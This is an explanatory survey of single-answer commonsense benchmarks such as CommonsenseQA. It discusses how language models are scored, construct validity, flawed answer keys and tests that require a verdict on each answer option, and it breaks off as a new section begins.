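# Single-answer commonsense benchmarks and compound answer options: what each shows about language models' reasoning

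## Commonsense questions with one right answer

In artificial intelligence research, commonsense reasoning means drawing conclusions from everyday knowledge that people rarely state, such as that cups hold water, old leftovers grow mould, and a person who wants company goes where other people are. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) treat it as a broad body of background knowledge about objects, events, social relations, beliefs and likely consequences, with no formal boundary. Something so loosely defined is hard to measure. Researchers mostly test language models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with an answer key. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and they learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next.

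Many of the best-known commonsense benchmarks are single-answer benchmarks, which are multiple-choice tests where exactly one option per question counts as correct. That option is the gold answer, and the rest are distractors. CommonsenseQA, from 2018, is among the most widely used, and other researchers have built new tests from its questions. *Watson & Holmes* (Leelawat and Griffin, 2026) lists four more single-answer benchmarks: Social IQa (everyday social situations), PIQA (practical tasks with physical objects), HellaSwag (the most plausible continuation of a scene) and WinoGrande (which of two nouns a pronoun refers to).

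### Building a question

Talmor, Herzig and colleagues (2018) built *CommonsenseQA* from ConceptNet, a public graph of everyday facts. Each of its 32 million entries links two concepts by a named relation, as in "gambler, CapableOf, lose money". The team removed vague relations such as RelatedTo, concepts more than four words long, and pairs of concepts with nearly the same spelling, which left 236,208 entries and 22 relations. They then grouped the entries into sets of three, in which one source concept has the same relation to three different target concepts. In one set, the source "river" has the relation AtLocation to the targets "waterfall", "bridge" and "valley".

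A crowd worker (someone paid to do small tasks online, here through Amazon Mechanical Turk) saw the source and the three targets and had to write three questions. Each question had to have one of the targets as its answer and rule out the other two. Rivers are associated with waterfalls, bridges and valleys, so the worker had to add a detail that made only one of them correct.

For "waterfall", the worker asked where on a river a person can hold a cup upright to catch water on a sunny day. An upright cup fills only from above, and the sunny day rules out rain, so the answer must be a place where the river falls, which excludes "bridge" and "valley". The worker then asked where one can stand on a river and watch water fall without getting wet. The correct answer to this question is "bridge", with "waterfall" now a distractor.

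The team thought three options made the test too easy, so workers added two more distractors to each question. The worker picked one from ConceptNet, again with the same relation to the source, and made up the other, which had to look related but be easy for a person to dismiss. For the cup question, the worker added "pebble" and "mountain", so the final options were waterfall, bridge, valley, pebble and mountain.

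Two other workers then tried each question and either chose an answer or marked the question as unanswerable. The team kept a question if at least one of them chose the intended answer. Of 16,242 questions written, 12,247 made it into the dataset, at 33 cents each. Some sources instead give 12,102, the number of questions in the version on Tel Aviv University's *CommonsenseQA LeaderBoard*.

The questions are less varied than their number suggests. Ten of the 122 writers produced more than 85% of them, and 47% came from the AtLocation relation, so much of the test is about where things are. The questions average about 13 words, and the answers are a word or two long.

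### Reading off an answer

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The evaluator has to decide how to turn these probabilities into a multiple-choice answer, and those decisions affect the score more than one might expect.

Evaluators commonly print the question, list the lettered options, and end the prompt with "Answer:". They can then have the model write its answer. *LOGICAL-COMMONSENSEQA* (Junias and Pacheco, 2026) allows three tokens of output and counts anything except a valid letter as wrong. Evaluators can instead use the model's probabilities directly. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (Song and Park, 2026) takes the model's raw scores for the letter tokens at the end of the prompt and rescales them to sum to one. If letter *i* has raw score *z*ᵢ, its probability is exp(*z*ᵢ) divided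 by the sum of exp(*z*) over all the letters. The letter with the highest probability counts as the model's answer.

The rescaling always produces an answer, even if the model was about to write something else. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case, in which the prompt quoted a multiple-choice question and then asked for a numerical forecast of how many readers would get it right. On 118 of 120 prompts, the likeliest next token from the model Qwen3-4B was a letter answering the quoted question. The permitted numbers together held a median probability of around 10⁻¹⁵, yet the rescaled scores still looked like forecasts. An ordinary CommonsenseQA prompt contains only one question, so this mix-up should not arise there, but checking how much probability the letters hold before trusting the result is easy.

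An older method, often called the cloze format, does without letters. The evaluator appends the text of each option to the question separately, computes the probability the model assigns to that text, usually divides by its length, and picks the option with the highest score. The two formats can give very different results. In *Models Know Models Best*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models both ways. The average on CommonsenseQA was 69.4% with letters and 39.7% with the cloze format, while on HellaSwag it was 34.4% with letters and 70.8% with the cloze format. Their explanation, which seems plausible, is that HellaSwag requires a natural continuation of a text, which models learn to produce in training, whereas CommonsenseQA questions are easier with all the options in view.

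A statement that a model scores 70% on a benchmark means little if it leaves out the evaluation method. *OLMES* (2024), a proposed standard for these evaluations, calls such statements "generally uninterpretable". It also points out that the cloze format cannot properly handle an option like "none of the above", because the format scores each option alone and that option's correctness depends on the others.

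### The measures and the prompts

Accuracy is the share of questions on which the model's choice matches the gold answer. The chance level is the accuracy expected from random guessing, which is 20% with five options and 25% with four. It can differ between evaluations of the same benchmark because evaluators sometimes remove options. Song and Park cut CommonsenseQA from five options to four to match their other benchmarks, dropping option E, or option D where E was the gold answer.

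Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for all the answer letters. For the letter B, for example, precision is the share of the model's B answers that were right, and recall is the share of questions with B as the gold answer that the model answered correctly. The F1 score for B is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Macro-F1 is meant to reveal when a model favours some answer letters over others. Suppose a five-option test spreads its gold answers evenly and a model always answers A. Its accuracy is 20%, but its macro-F1 is only about 7%, because four of the five letters score zero. When gold answers are evenly spread and the model has no strong favourite, the two measures are nearly equal. LLaMA-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, scored 72.2% on both when Junias and Pacheco tested it on CommonsenseQA. Macro-F1 isn't meaningful when the right answer is always in the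 same position, so Gevers and Daelemans leave it out for one of their tasks.

A zero-shot prompt contains no solved examples. Junias and Pacheco's has four parts: an instruction to reply with a single capital letter, the question, the lettered options and the word "Answer:". A few-shot prompt puts solved questions before these, and theirs uses one to three. Fine-tuning, unlike prompting, changes the model itself by training it further, typically on questions from the benchmark's training portion, so fine-tuned and zero-shot scores measure different things.

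Chain-of-thought prompting means instructing the model to write out its reasoning before it answers. Written reasoning takes more tokens, so Junias and Pacheco raised the output limit from three tokens to between 200 and 300 for those runs. Many recent models do something similar without being instructed to. Leelawat and Griffin call them reasoning models and describe how developers trained one, DeepSeek-R1, by rewarding both correct final answers and readable reasoning steps.

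### Scores since 2018

Talmor and colleagues reported the first scores in the original paper, which they posted in late 2018 and presented at a conference in 2019. Their best model was BERT-large, a Google language model, which reached 55.9% after they fine-tuned it on the benchmark. Language models without such training scored 26.1% at best, not far above guessing. The human score was 88.9%, based on the majority vote of five workers on each of 100 random questions. One person would probably do somewhat worse.

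Talmor and colleagues also replaced the hard distractors with random concepts from ConceptNet, and BERT-large then scored 92.3%. So most of the difficulty for that model lay in telling the correct answer from close competitors, and very little in finding the right general area. An analysis of 100 questions supports this. BERT-large did well (77.7%) where a surface clue gave the answer away, as when the question mentions laughing and the answer is "humor". It did worst (23.8%) where the correct answer had to meet two conditions and a distractor met only one, though only 23 of the 100 questions were like this.

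Models caught up with the human figure within three years. In late 2021 Microsoft's *Azure AI milestone* announced that a system called KEAR had reached 89.4% and so performed better than people. Its lead was only half a point, and with 100 questions, the human figure could easily be off by six points in either direction from sampling alone. "About level" would have been a safer description. The leaderboard also carries a warning that entries drawing on ConceptNet may be able to spot the distractor that the worker made up, since it did not come from ConceptNet, leaving them four options to choose from.

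Scores have hardly moved since. The newest are in *General Decision Models* (October 2026), for which Duan, Lin and colleagues tested 25 model set-ups on 200 CommonsenseQA questions. OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol and GPT-6-Luna both got 86.5% with reasoning switched off. The open model Qwen3.8-27B got 84.5% without reasoning and 90.5% with it. The top score, 91.0%, went to SII-Decision-27B, which the team built by training the same Qwen model to give in one step the answers it would otherwise reach by reasoning. That may not be the record, because HyperAI's *Common Sense Reasoning On Commonsenseqa*, which collects results from many papers, lists 92.54% for an older model, GPT-4o, with a special prompting method.

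Differences this small mean little. On 200 questions, the sampling error is four or five points either way, which covers the range from 86.5% to 91.0%, including the human figure. The main change since 2021 is that general-purpose models now score near the human figure without being fine-tuned for the test. Song and Park describe multiple-choice benchmarks in general as close to saturation, meaning that scores have little room left to rise, and CommonsenseQA fits that description. Errors in the answer key may account for some of the remaining ten points.

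Junias and Pacheco argue that benchmarks like CommonsenseQA "substantially overestimate" models' commonsense reasoning, because picking one best answer does not test whether a model can judge if both, at least one, or neither of two answers is plausible. To check this, they built LOGICAL-COMMONSENSEQA, in which every option joins two simple answers with AND, OR or NEITHER/NOR.

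## The argument that one-answer scores overstate reasoning

When Junias and Pacheco write that benchmarks like CommonsenseQA overestimate models' reasoning, they rely on an argument that they never set out step by step. It has four premises:

1. A model can answer a single-answer question correctly by ranking the options, which means ordering them by plausibility and picking the top one.
2. Ranking requires no verdict on any option (a yes-or-no judgment on whether that answer is acceptable in its own right) and no view of how the options relate to each other.
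3. Commonsense reasoning includes such verdicts and relations: that two things are both plausible, that at least one is, or that neither is.
4. Models that rank well often fail at these judgments.

If all four premises hold, a high score on a single-answer benchmark overstates how well a model reasons about everyday matters. Premises 1 to 3 concern what the test requires and what counts as commonsense reasoning, so we can assess them largely by argument. Premise 4 concerns how real models behave, which only experiments can settle.

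### Same ranking, different verdicts

In an invented example, the question is "What could you use to write a name on a cardboard box?" and the gold answer is "marker". Two imaginary models rate each option's plausibility between 0 and 1 and accept any option rated above 0.5.

| Option | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| marker | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| pen | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| crayon | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| pencil | 0.70 | 0.20 |
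| spoon | 0.05 | 0.01 |

Both models rank the options in the same order and choose "marker", so both are marked correct. But Model X would accept four of the answers and Model Y only one. Model X is right, since people often write on boxes with pens, crayons and pencils. On a benchmark of such questions, the two models would have the same accuracy and macro-F1.

This is because a model's choice depends only on the order of the numbers, while its verdict on an option depends on whether that option's number passes the 0.5 cut-off. Let *s*ᵢ be the plausibility of option *i*, and let *f* be any strictly increasing function. The same option then has the highest *s*ᵢ and the highest *f*(*s*ᵢ). So *f* can move every option except "marker" below the cut-off, as in Model Y's column, without changing the model's answer.

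The letter probabilities behind the choice don't show how highly the model rated each option, because adding the same constant to every letter's raw score leaves the probabilities unchanged. In principle, a model that rated all five options highly and a model that rated all five poorly could show identical probabilities. A probability of 90% for B means that B scored well above the other options, but B could still be a bad answer.

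Some early systems only ranked the options. The versions of GPT and BERT that Talmor and colleagues tested scored each option separately with the question and picked the highest-scoring one. Because they never processed two options together, they could not use any relation between them. BERT-large still reached its 55.9% this way. A much cruder method, which few people would call reasoning, compared word vectors, which are lists of numbers that place words with related uses close together, and chose the answer closest to the question. It got 29.1% with the real distractors and 54.0% with random ones.

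This is weaker evidence about the 90% scores of recent models, which are usually given all the lettered options together and can compare them. But premise 1 requires only that ranking the options is enough to score the point, whether or not a particular model answers that way.

Premise 2 still holds, but it is less simple than the table suggests. Talmor and colleagues found that in 31 of 100 questions the gold answer was more specific than one of the distractors. For a question about where a well-used toy car is likely to be, the gold answer is "child's room" and one distractor is "own home". A car in the child's room is normally also in the home, so ranking by probability alone would favour the distractor. The model has to rank options by how good an answer each one is, which includes how informative it is. Noticing that one place is inside the other would help, but a model could also succeed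 by scoring all vague answers lower.

### What "overstate" means

The argument is that people draw the wrong conclusion from an accurate benchmark score. Suppose a model scores 90% on CommonsenseQA and would also score 90% on new questions written in the same way. The score is then accurate, but it would be a mistake to conclude from it that the model reasons well about everyday life. This is a separate problem from inflated scores, which can occur when a model saw the test questions during training and may do worse on fresh ones.

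Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, write an inference from a benchmark as *M* ∧ *A* → *I*, where *M* is the measured score, *A* is a set of assumptions and *I* is the conclusion. A bolder conclusion needs more assumptions. To infer that a model will do equally well on similar questions, one need only assume that the test questions are numerous, independent of the model, and from the same source as the new ones. To infer that the model is good at a general task, one must also assume that the benchmark captures the essential aspects of that task, that its data cover the task's range, and that its scoring reflects success at it. The argument about single-answer tests is an objection only to this second inference.

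ImageNet, Freiesleben and Zezulka's own case study, has a similar problem. This image-recognition benchmark gives each picture one correct label, although about a fifth of the pictures have several plausible ones. To compensate, it counts a model as right if the correct label is among the model's five guesses. For a picture of a miniature schnauzer, the guesses "miniature schnauzer", "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan" would count as right, even though four of them are absurd. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet scores are a poor guide to error rates elsewhere but a good guide to which models are better, because the models rank in mostly the same order on other image tests.

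According to *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2025), commonsense benchmarks should support the same claim, so the model with the highest HellaSwag score should have the best commonsense reasoning. The evidence so far is discouraging. Gevers and Daelemans ran 23 open models on four commonsense benchmarks (not including CommonsenseQA) and on eight tasks that call for everyday inference, such as understanding an indirect request. The benchmarks were most useful for predicting performance on two tasks, one about people's false beliefs and one about physical events in short stories. On average, a model's rank shifted by six places between a benchmark and a task. That is a large shift among 23 models, though some of the task sets had well under 100 items, which would change the order somewhat by itself.

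"Overestimate" also suggests that there is a true amount of reasoning to compare the score with, but nobody has such a figure. In *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning*, a review of more than 300 papers, Anand, Ramesh and colleagues (2026) argue that reasoning in language models is a family of behaviours, shaped partly by how researchers test for it. If a model scores 90% on one test and 60% on another, it would be wrong to say that the first test overstates its reasoning by 30 points.

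The gap between ranking and verdicts can also make a score too low. If Model X had rated "pen" at 0.96, it would have chosen "pen" and lost the point, even though all its verdicts would still have been correct. Premises 1 to 3 therefore show only that single-answer scores don't measure verdicts. The conclusion that these scores overstate reasoning also depends on premise 4.

### Construct validity

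Psychologists have long called this a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its users say it measures. They face it too, because they measure things that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, complains that researchers often report benchmark results as if they were capabilities. He points out that people who want to use a model for mathematics care whether it can do mathematics, and that a particular test matters to them only as evidence of that.

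Content validity, a part of construct validity, is the extent to which a test covers all the important aspects of what it is meant to measure. Covering only some of them is called construct underrepresentation, which *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists among the threats to trials of AI tools. Premises 2 and 3 together amount to the claim that single-answer benchmarks have this problem because they cover only the choice of a best answer.

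Kearns hopes to estimate a capability better by combining many benchmarks, so that their separate flaws average out. This makes sense for flaws that differ from test to test, such as mistakes in an answer key, but it wouldn't help with an omission that the tests share. The other well-known commonsense benchmarks are also single-answer tests, so averaging them with CommonsenseQA would still leave verdicts unmeasured.

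Stretching a result in this way is common. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks and found that only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence for construct validity. In a worked example, they judge GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, to be a generally valid test of school mathematics, but they want more clarity when its results are interpreted as showing "logical reasoning" and not just the ability to solve "math problems". When something has several components, they advise measuring each one separately. For commonsense reasoning, that would mean separate scores for choosing the best answer, judging single answers and relating answers to each other.

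### Knowledge or reasoning?

The CommonsenseQA paper arguably presents the benchmark as a test of knowledge, not reasoning. Its subtitle describes a challenge "targeting commonsense knowledge", and its conclusion repeats that aim. Other researchers have treated it as a reasoning test. Leelawat and Griffin, for instance, describe it as a test of everyday knowledge but list it under reasoning benchmarks. So the complaint should be aimed mainly at how people use the score.

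The reply only partly works, however, because the fact that a pen can write on cardboard is itself everyday knowledge. Model Y gets this wrong but loses no points, so its score would overstate its knowledge as well.

Knowledge and reasoning are also hard to separate, and Bean and colleagues name commonsense reasoning as one area where this is so. In *Beyond Surface Simplicity*, Lian, Sun and colleagues (2025) tried to separate them by applying a framework called ReComSBench to CommonsenseQA and three other benchmarks. They define reasoning as producing new knowledge from known knowledge. One of their examples is the CommonsenseQA question "Where do all animals live?", with the options "the moon", "fairgrounds", "surface of earth", "meadow" and "zoos". A model relying on association might choose "meadow" or "zoos", since animals live in both, but only "surface of earth" fits the word "all".

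To estimate how much reasoning a question needs, Lian and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B write several lines of reasoning for it. They kept the ones that reached the gold answer, extracted the facts in each, and chose the line with the fewest facts. They then removed any facts already in the question. The number of facts left is the question's reasoning difficulty.

They sorted the CommonsenseQA questions by this number and had models answer them without writing out their reasoning. Llama-3.1-8B got 84.1% on the easiest third and 59.3% on the hardest third. Google's Gemma2-9B got 87.3% and 67.7%. They then added the extracted facts to the prompt, hoping to remove the need for reasoning. Llama's overall accuracy rose from 73.2% to 83.8%, and the gap between its easiest and hardest thirds shrank from 24.8 points to 6.9.

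The drop on harder questions is good evidence that CommonsenseQA questions differ in how much a model has to work out, though a question that needs more facts may also demand more knowledge. The experiment with added facts is harder to interpret because the facts came from reasoning that had already reached the gold answer. In the team's example, the added facts include that the earth's surface meets the living conditions of all animals, which nearly gives the answer away. Lian and colleagues also concede that the generated facts may not match the background knowledge a question requires.

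Still, their results count against a crude version of the argument, in which ranking is mere word association. Good distractors can force a model to reason in order to rank. One CommonsenseQA question asks what you can do on a hot day to enjoy something cool and sweet. To rank "eat ice cream" above "fresh cake", a model has to check both conditions, because the cake is sweet but not cool. This takes a little combined reasoning about two properties of one answer, and the only verdict it requires on the cake is that it is worse than the ice cream. So a high score can reflect real reasoning, and premise 2 is true only in the narrow form given above, that ranking requires no verdicts and no relations between answers.

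### Are verdicts and relations part of common sense?

The case is strong for verdicts. Ranking fails whenever every option is bad. Someone with a burning pan of oil and only water and paper towels within reach should use neither, and knowing which is less bad doesn't help much. Ranking also fails when several options are good and the choice between them depends on something else, such as what is in the drawer. People make judgments like these constantly, so it would be odd to say that a system had common sense if it could only name the best item on a list.

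It is more doubtful that judging how answers relate to each other tests common sense. Junias and Pacheco give the example of a fox that walks from the city into the forest. It might be looking for its natural habitat or for shelter from disturbances, and they argue that a competent reasoner should see that both are plausible. But anyone who has accepted each answer separately only needs to know what "both" means to reach that conclusion. A critic could say that only the two separate judgments take common sense, and that combining them is elementary logic, or just reading.

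Some relations between answers do take common sense to judge. Driving to a party is plausible, and so is drinking heavily there, but a sensible plan doesn't include both. Judging each answer separately is not enough here, because the answers affect each other. Junias and Pacheco's AND requires only that each answer be plausible independently, so it doesn't cover such conflicts.

No agreed definition settles where common sense ends and logic begins. Bean and colleagues found that 47.8% of the definitions in the benchmarks they reviewed were contested. Premise 3 therefore holds for verdicts, but whether it holds for relations depends partly on how broadly one uses the term "common sense".

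### What would test premise 4

The most direct test would be to take questions that a model already answers correctly and ask it to judge each option separately. A lower score on different questions might only mean that they were harder. The benchmark's answer key can't be used to score these judgments, because it counts "pen" as wrong in the box question, so the tester needs people's judgments of every option.

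Scoring should count both good answers rejected and bad answers accepted, because a model can avoid the first error by accepting everything and the second by rejecting everything. Random guessing gets 50% on yes-or-no questions and 20% on five-option questions, so raw scores on the two formats are not comparable. Testing a group of people on the same task would show how much of any shortfall comes from the task itself.

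Testing relations takes more care, because errors in individual verdicts add up. If a model gets each verdict right 90% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will get both verdicts in a pair right 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and all five verdicts on a question right only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Even a model that combines its verdicts perfectly would therefore fall from 90% to 81% on pairs. Only a larger fall would suggest trouble with combining, and the tester would still have to check that unusual wording hadn't confused the model, for example by putting the same judgment in plainer words.

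Premise 4 is about models that rank well, so the best evidence for or against it comes from models at or near the human score. Failures by a model that scores 70% on CommonsenseQA would be weak support, because such a model already ranks wrongly on three questions in ten. If the verdicts of high-scoring models were about as good as their rankings, single-answer scores would be a fair proxy for the quality of those verdicts, even though the benchmarks do not test verdicts directly. The argument that the scores overstate reasoning would then fail, even if premises 1 to 3 were true.

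## Questions with several plausible answers

Single-answer benchmarks assume that each question has one right answer, or at least one clearly better than the rest. The invented question about writing on a cardboard box breaks that assumption, since a pen or a crayon would do. Palta, Balepur and colleagues (2024), in *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning*, checked how often real benchmark questions have the same problem.

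### Rating each answer alone

The study used 125 random questions from CommonsenseQA and 125 from Social IQa, which offers three answers per question. Five people rated each of the 1,000 answer options on a scale from 1 to 5 (impossible, technically possible, plausible, likely, very likely), which gave 5,000 ratings. Nobody rated more than one option from the same question, so people could not base a rating on a comparison with the other options.

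| Average rating | Social IQa | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|
| Gold answer | 3.86 | 4.23 |
| Highest-rated answer | 3.98 | 4.33 |
| Second-highest-rated answer | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Lowest-rated answer | 2.12 | 1.43 |

The best distractor on CommonsenseQA had an average rating between 3.23 and 3.33, slightly better than "plausible". The table gives only a range because the second-highest-rated answer, which averaged 3.23, is usually a distractor but sometimes the gold answer. On any question, the best distractor is rated at least as high as the second-highest-rated answer, and no higher than the sum of the top two ratings minus the gold answer's rating.

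The second-highest rating varies widely around its average, with a standard deviation of 0.99, nearly a full point on the scale, so some questions have several good answers and others only one. One CommonsenseQA question asks what you might do plenty of when you get together with friends to watch a film. Palta and colleagues consider "enjoy stories", "pass time" and "have fun" all acceptable. In a Social IQa question, Ash has retaken a failed test and done better, and the model must say how Ash will feel. People rated "proud" 4.8, "relieved" 4.2 and "accomplished" 3.6. All three are plausible, but the answer key marks "proud", the top-rated one, as wrong.

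These ratings support the view that single-answer questions test how models rank plausible answers. A model that judges each answer well would accept all three of Ash's feelings, but it can score the point only by guessing which one the benchmark's makers preferred. The ratings describe only the questions, so they don't show that models judge answers badly.

### When the key is wrong

In 28 of the 125 questions from each benchmark (22.4%), which Palta and colleagues call "plausibly problematic", the top-rated answer was not the gold answer. The margins were small, so this doesn't show that 22.4% of the keys are wrong. On CommonsenseQA, the top-rated answer scored an average of 0.10 points higher than the gold answer across all 125 questions. Only the 28 mismatches contribute to that difference, so in those questions the gold answer scored a little under half a point lower on average. Two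 of the five raters each giving the gold answer one point less would almost account for that gap.

Rating answers alone can also favour a vague answer over a more informative one, such as "own home" over "child's room" in the toy-car question.

Palta and colleagues therefore also had people answer the questions with all the options shown, and collected at least five votes per question. The majority chose the gold answer on just over 87% of the questions from each benchmark. This suggests that the gold answer differs from most people's choice on about one question in eight, which seems a better estimate of the error rate than 22.4%.

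Some of the questions are flawed. One asks what a person would need to do if their captain died at sea, and the options are "cross street", "have a party", "experience life", "cross road" and "man crew". The team read through the mismatches and found that the most common faults were ambiguity and options that didn't fit the question. Most of the 28 other questions they checked from each benchmark had no obvious fault.

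Faulty answer keys limit scores, so a single-answer score can understate a model's ability. An early 2024 version of GPT-4 matched the gold answer on 92.0% of the sound CommonsenseQA questions and 59.3% of the problematic ones. The majority human answer matched it on 92.6% and 70.4%. Across both sets of questions, GPT-4 scored 84.3% and the human majority scored 87.4%.

The gap between GPT-4 and people on the 27 problematic questions is only three correct answers, 16 against 19. The 92.0% may also be slightly inflated, because sorting questions by whether people's ratings agree with the answer key probably leaves the easier ones in the sound group.

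This helps explain why CommonsenseQA scores have levelled off. A model that always gave the most popular human answer would score about 87%, and the newest models are around that level or slightly above it. To score much higher, a model has to match the answer key on questions where most people prefer another answer, which is easier if it saw the questions in training.

Other benchmarks have the same problem. In *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) had 117 people rate the options for 30 questions from each of nine benchmarks. People's answers matched the published labels 69.7% of the time on average, and 68% of the time on Social IQa. On a test of whether a remark is supportive, they matched only 45% of the time, which is worse than guessing. These figures are for individuals, who agree with published labels less often than a majority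 vote does.

Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues (2024), in *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning*, measured how much people's labels vary on two further benchmarks. In some cases this variation changed the estimate of human performance by almost 10 percent, and it changed ChatGPT's by more than 4 percent. One component, level noise, is the standard deviation of the annotators' average labels. It is high when people have different cut-offs for what counts as acceptable, as Models X and Y did, so that some say yes more readily than others.

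Bad labels seem to change models' scores more than their ranking. Gevers and Daelemans compared four commonsense benchmarks with cleaned or reworded versions, including a version of Social IQa cut from about 2,000 questions to 1,300. The 23 models ranked in much the same order on the original and new versions, except on a reworded WinoGrande. The new versions were also no better at predicting performance on other tasks.

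### Models' ratings and models' choices

Palta and colleagues also gave the rating task to nine models. The results provide some early evidence on premise 4, that models that rank well often fail at verdicts. Yi 6B, a small open model, chose the gold answer on 79.1% of the CommonsenseQA questions, not far behind GPT-4's 84.3%. But its ratings of single answers correlated only 0.40 with people's ratings (1 would be a perfect correlation), while GPT-4's correlated 0.78.

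The models were also less consistent than people. When people rated each answer on its own, their top-rated answer matched the majority's choice from the full list on 77.2% of CommonsenseQA questions. The models' ratings and choices matched 52.7% of the time on average. Yi 6B could rank the options when it saw them together, but its choices matched its ratings of single answers only 31.6% of the time.

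Part of this gap may come from the method. A model gave each answer one whole-number rating, so ties for first place were more likely than with the average of five people's ratings. Small models may also have trouble using a five-point scale. Stronger models did better, with GPT-4's ratings and choices matching 69.4% of the time. The gap is decent evidence for premise 4 in small models from 2024 but weak evidence about models near the human score.

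### How much common sense people share

Even a perfect answer key would reflect only what most people think. Whiting and Watts (2024), in *A framework for quantifying individual and collective common sense*, studied how much people agree. They collected 4,407 short statements and showed a random 50 to each of 2,046 people in the US. Participants said whether they agreed with each statement and whether they thought most others would.

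*A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (Nguyen, Watts and Whiting, 2025) uses the answers to measure each statement's consensus and awareness. If a share *d* of people agree with a statement, its consensus is *c* = 2 × |*d* − 0.5|, which is 0 for an even split and 1 when everyone gives the same answer. Its awareness, *a*, is the share of people who correctly predicted the majority view. The overall score is √(*c* × *a*).

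For "Experience is imperative to run a country", 19 of 22 people agreed, so *d* is 0.86 and consensus is 0.73. Awareness is 0.95 because 21 of the 22 predicted that most people would agree. The overall score is 0.83. For "Eighty percent of success is showing up", only 12 of 21 people agreed, so consensus is 0.14.

When Nguyen and colleagues split the raters into two random halves, the two sets of statement scores had a correlation of only 0.60. People probably disagree less about benchmark questions, because the collection includes many aphorisms and lines from political campaign emails, and raters agreed more about facts than about opinions. Only 581 statements came from ConceptNet, the source of CommonsenseQA.

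The same two measures work for a single person or model. Consensus is how often their answer matches the majority's, and awareness is how often they predict the majority's answer correctly. Nguyen and colleagues tested 35 models, all from 2025 or earlier, and 25 scored below the median person. The best, Mixtral-8x22B, scored higher than 64.5% of people. People had an advantage because their own answers counted toward the majority, but the team reports similar results with a different formula that accounts for this.

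This test involves verdicts without ranking, and the models' results on it showed no clear relation to their scores on another commonsense benchmark. That fits premise 4 only loosely, because a model that disagrees with most American crowd workers about an aphorism hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

### Arguments can change a verdict

A person's judgment of an answer can also change. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2025) took 100 questions from the earlier study and used the gold answer and one random distractor from each. GPT-4o wrote a short argument for each answer and another against it. New raters then saw each answer with one or both of its arguments. The arguments only pointed out circumstances that might hold, without adding evidence. For instance, one argument against listening to the radio in a bedroom for privacy was that people often share bedrooms.

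On CommonsenseQA, supporting arguments raised people's average rating of distractors by 0.45 points, and opposing arguments lowered their average rating of gold answers by 1.08. Oddly, supporting arguments also lowered the ratings of gold answers, by 0.44. Palta and colleagues suggest that arguing for something obvious makes people doubt that it is obvious. Another possible cause is that the ratings without arguments came from different people in the earlier study.

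Seventeen models did the same task, and most of the shifts were larger than people's. OpenAI's models raised their average rating of CommonsenseQA distractors from 2.24 to 3.27 after a supporting argument, and lowered their average rating of gold answers from 4.30 to 2.56 after an opposing one. If the cut-off for an acceptable answer is 3, "plausible", the distractors became acceptable on average and the gold answers became unacceptable. These models may have been unusually receptive to arguments by GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, but models from other developers moved in the same directions. A model that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict might sway itself similarly, though the experiment didn't test this.

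### Giving credit for several answers

Boratko, Li and colleagues (2020) based *ProtoQA*, an early benchmark that accepts several answers to each question, on the format of the American game show Family Feud. They put each test question to 100 people and grouped the replies by meaning. When they asked what people usually do before leaving for work, 43 replies were about showering or cleaning, 30 were about breakfast, and the rest fell into smaller groups such as locking the door, saying goodbye and praying.

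A model must produce its own ranked list of answers. Each answer that matches a group earns as many points as the group has replies, and each group counts only once. The final score is a percentage of the most points possible with that number of answers. With one answer allowed, a model that gave "eat breakfast" would score 30/43, or 70%. With two allowed, "shower" and "eat breakfast" would get full marks, but "shower" and "wash" would score only 43/73, or 59%, because both belong to the same group. With five answers per question, the best model in 2020, a fine-tuned GPT-2, scored 46.6%, while people scored 76.0%.

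ProtoQA rewards popular answers, so an acceptable answer can score low. Praying before work, for example, earns few points because few people thought of it. *Every Answer Matters* (Cheng, Boratko and colleagues, 2024) compares the full distribution of a model's answers with that of people's answers. It measures the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of *P*(*x*) × log(*P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*)) over all groups of answers *x*, where *P* is the share of people's answers in a group and *Q* is the share of the model's. The divergence is zero when the two distributions match, and it grows when the model rarely gives an answer that many people give.

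Even when a benchmark collects many answers to each question, models can still be scored on how they rank them. *Estimating Commonsense Plausibility through Semantic Shifts* (2025) uses 55 of the same questions and scores models mainly on whether they put the answers in the right order.

To account for disagreement, a test of verdicts would have to keep the spread of several people's judgments on each answer, as Ying and colleagues recommend. They found that people were often very confident in middling ratings, so a rating of "somewhat" can be a firm opinion. The test would also have to state its cut-off for an acceptable answer, because people may differ on whether "technically possible" is enough.

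Scoring would have to allow for answers that people disagree about. If 57% of people accept an answer, no yes-or-no verdict can agree with more than 57% of them, and marking "no" as wrong would be harsh. A sensible compromise would be to ask for yes-or-no verdicts only where people largely agree, and elsewhere to compare the model's probability of saying yes with the share of people who do. Reliable labels matter even more for compound options, where one wrong label can make the whole option's label wrong.

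Palta and colleagues consider their method too expensive to run easily on an entire benchmark. They spent $1,052 on 250 questions, so covering all of CommonsenseQA would cost roughly $50,000.

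## Tests that need a verdict on every answer

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of premise 4, that models that rank answers well often fail at verdicts. Their paper, *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (MCQA is multiple-choice question answering), used exam questions from MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, and MedMCQA, which covers medicine. They left out questions that required calculation.

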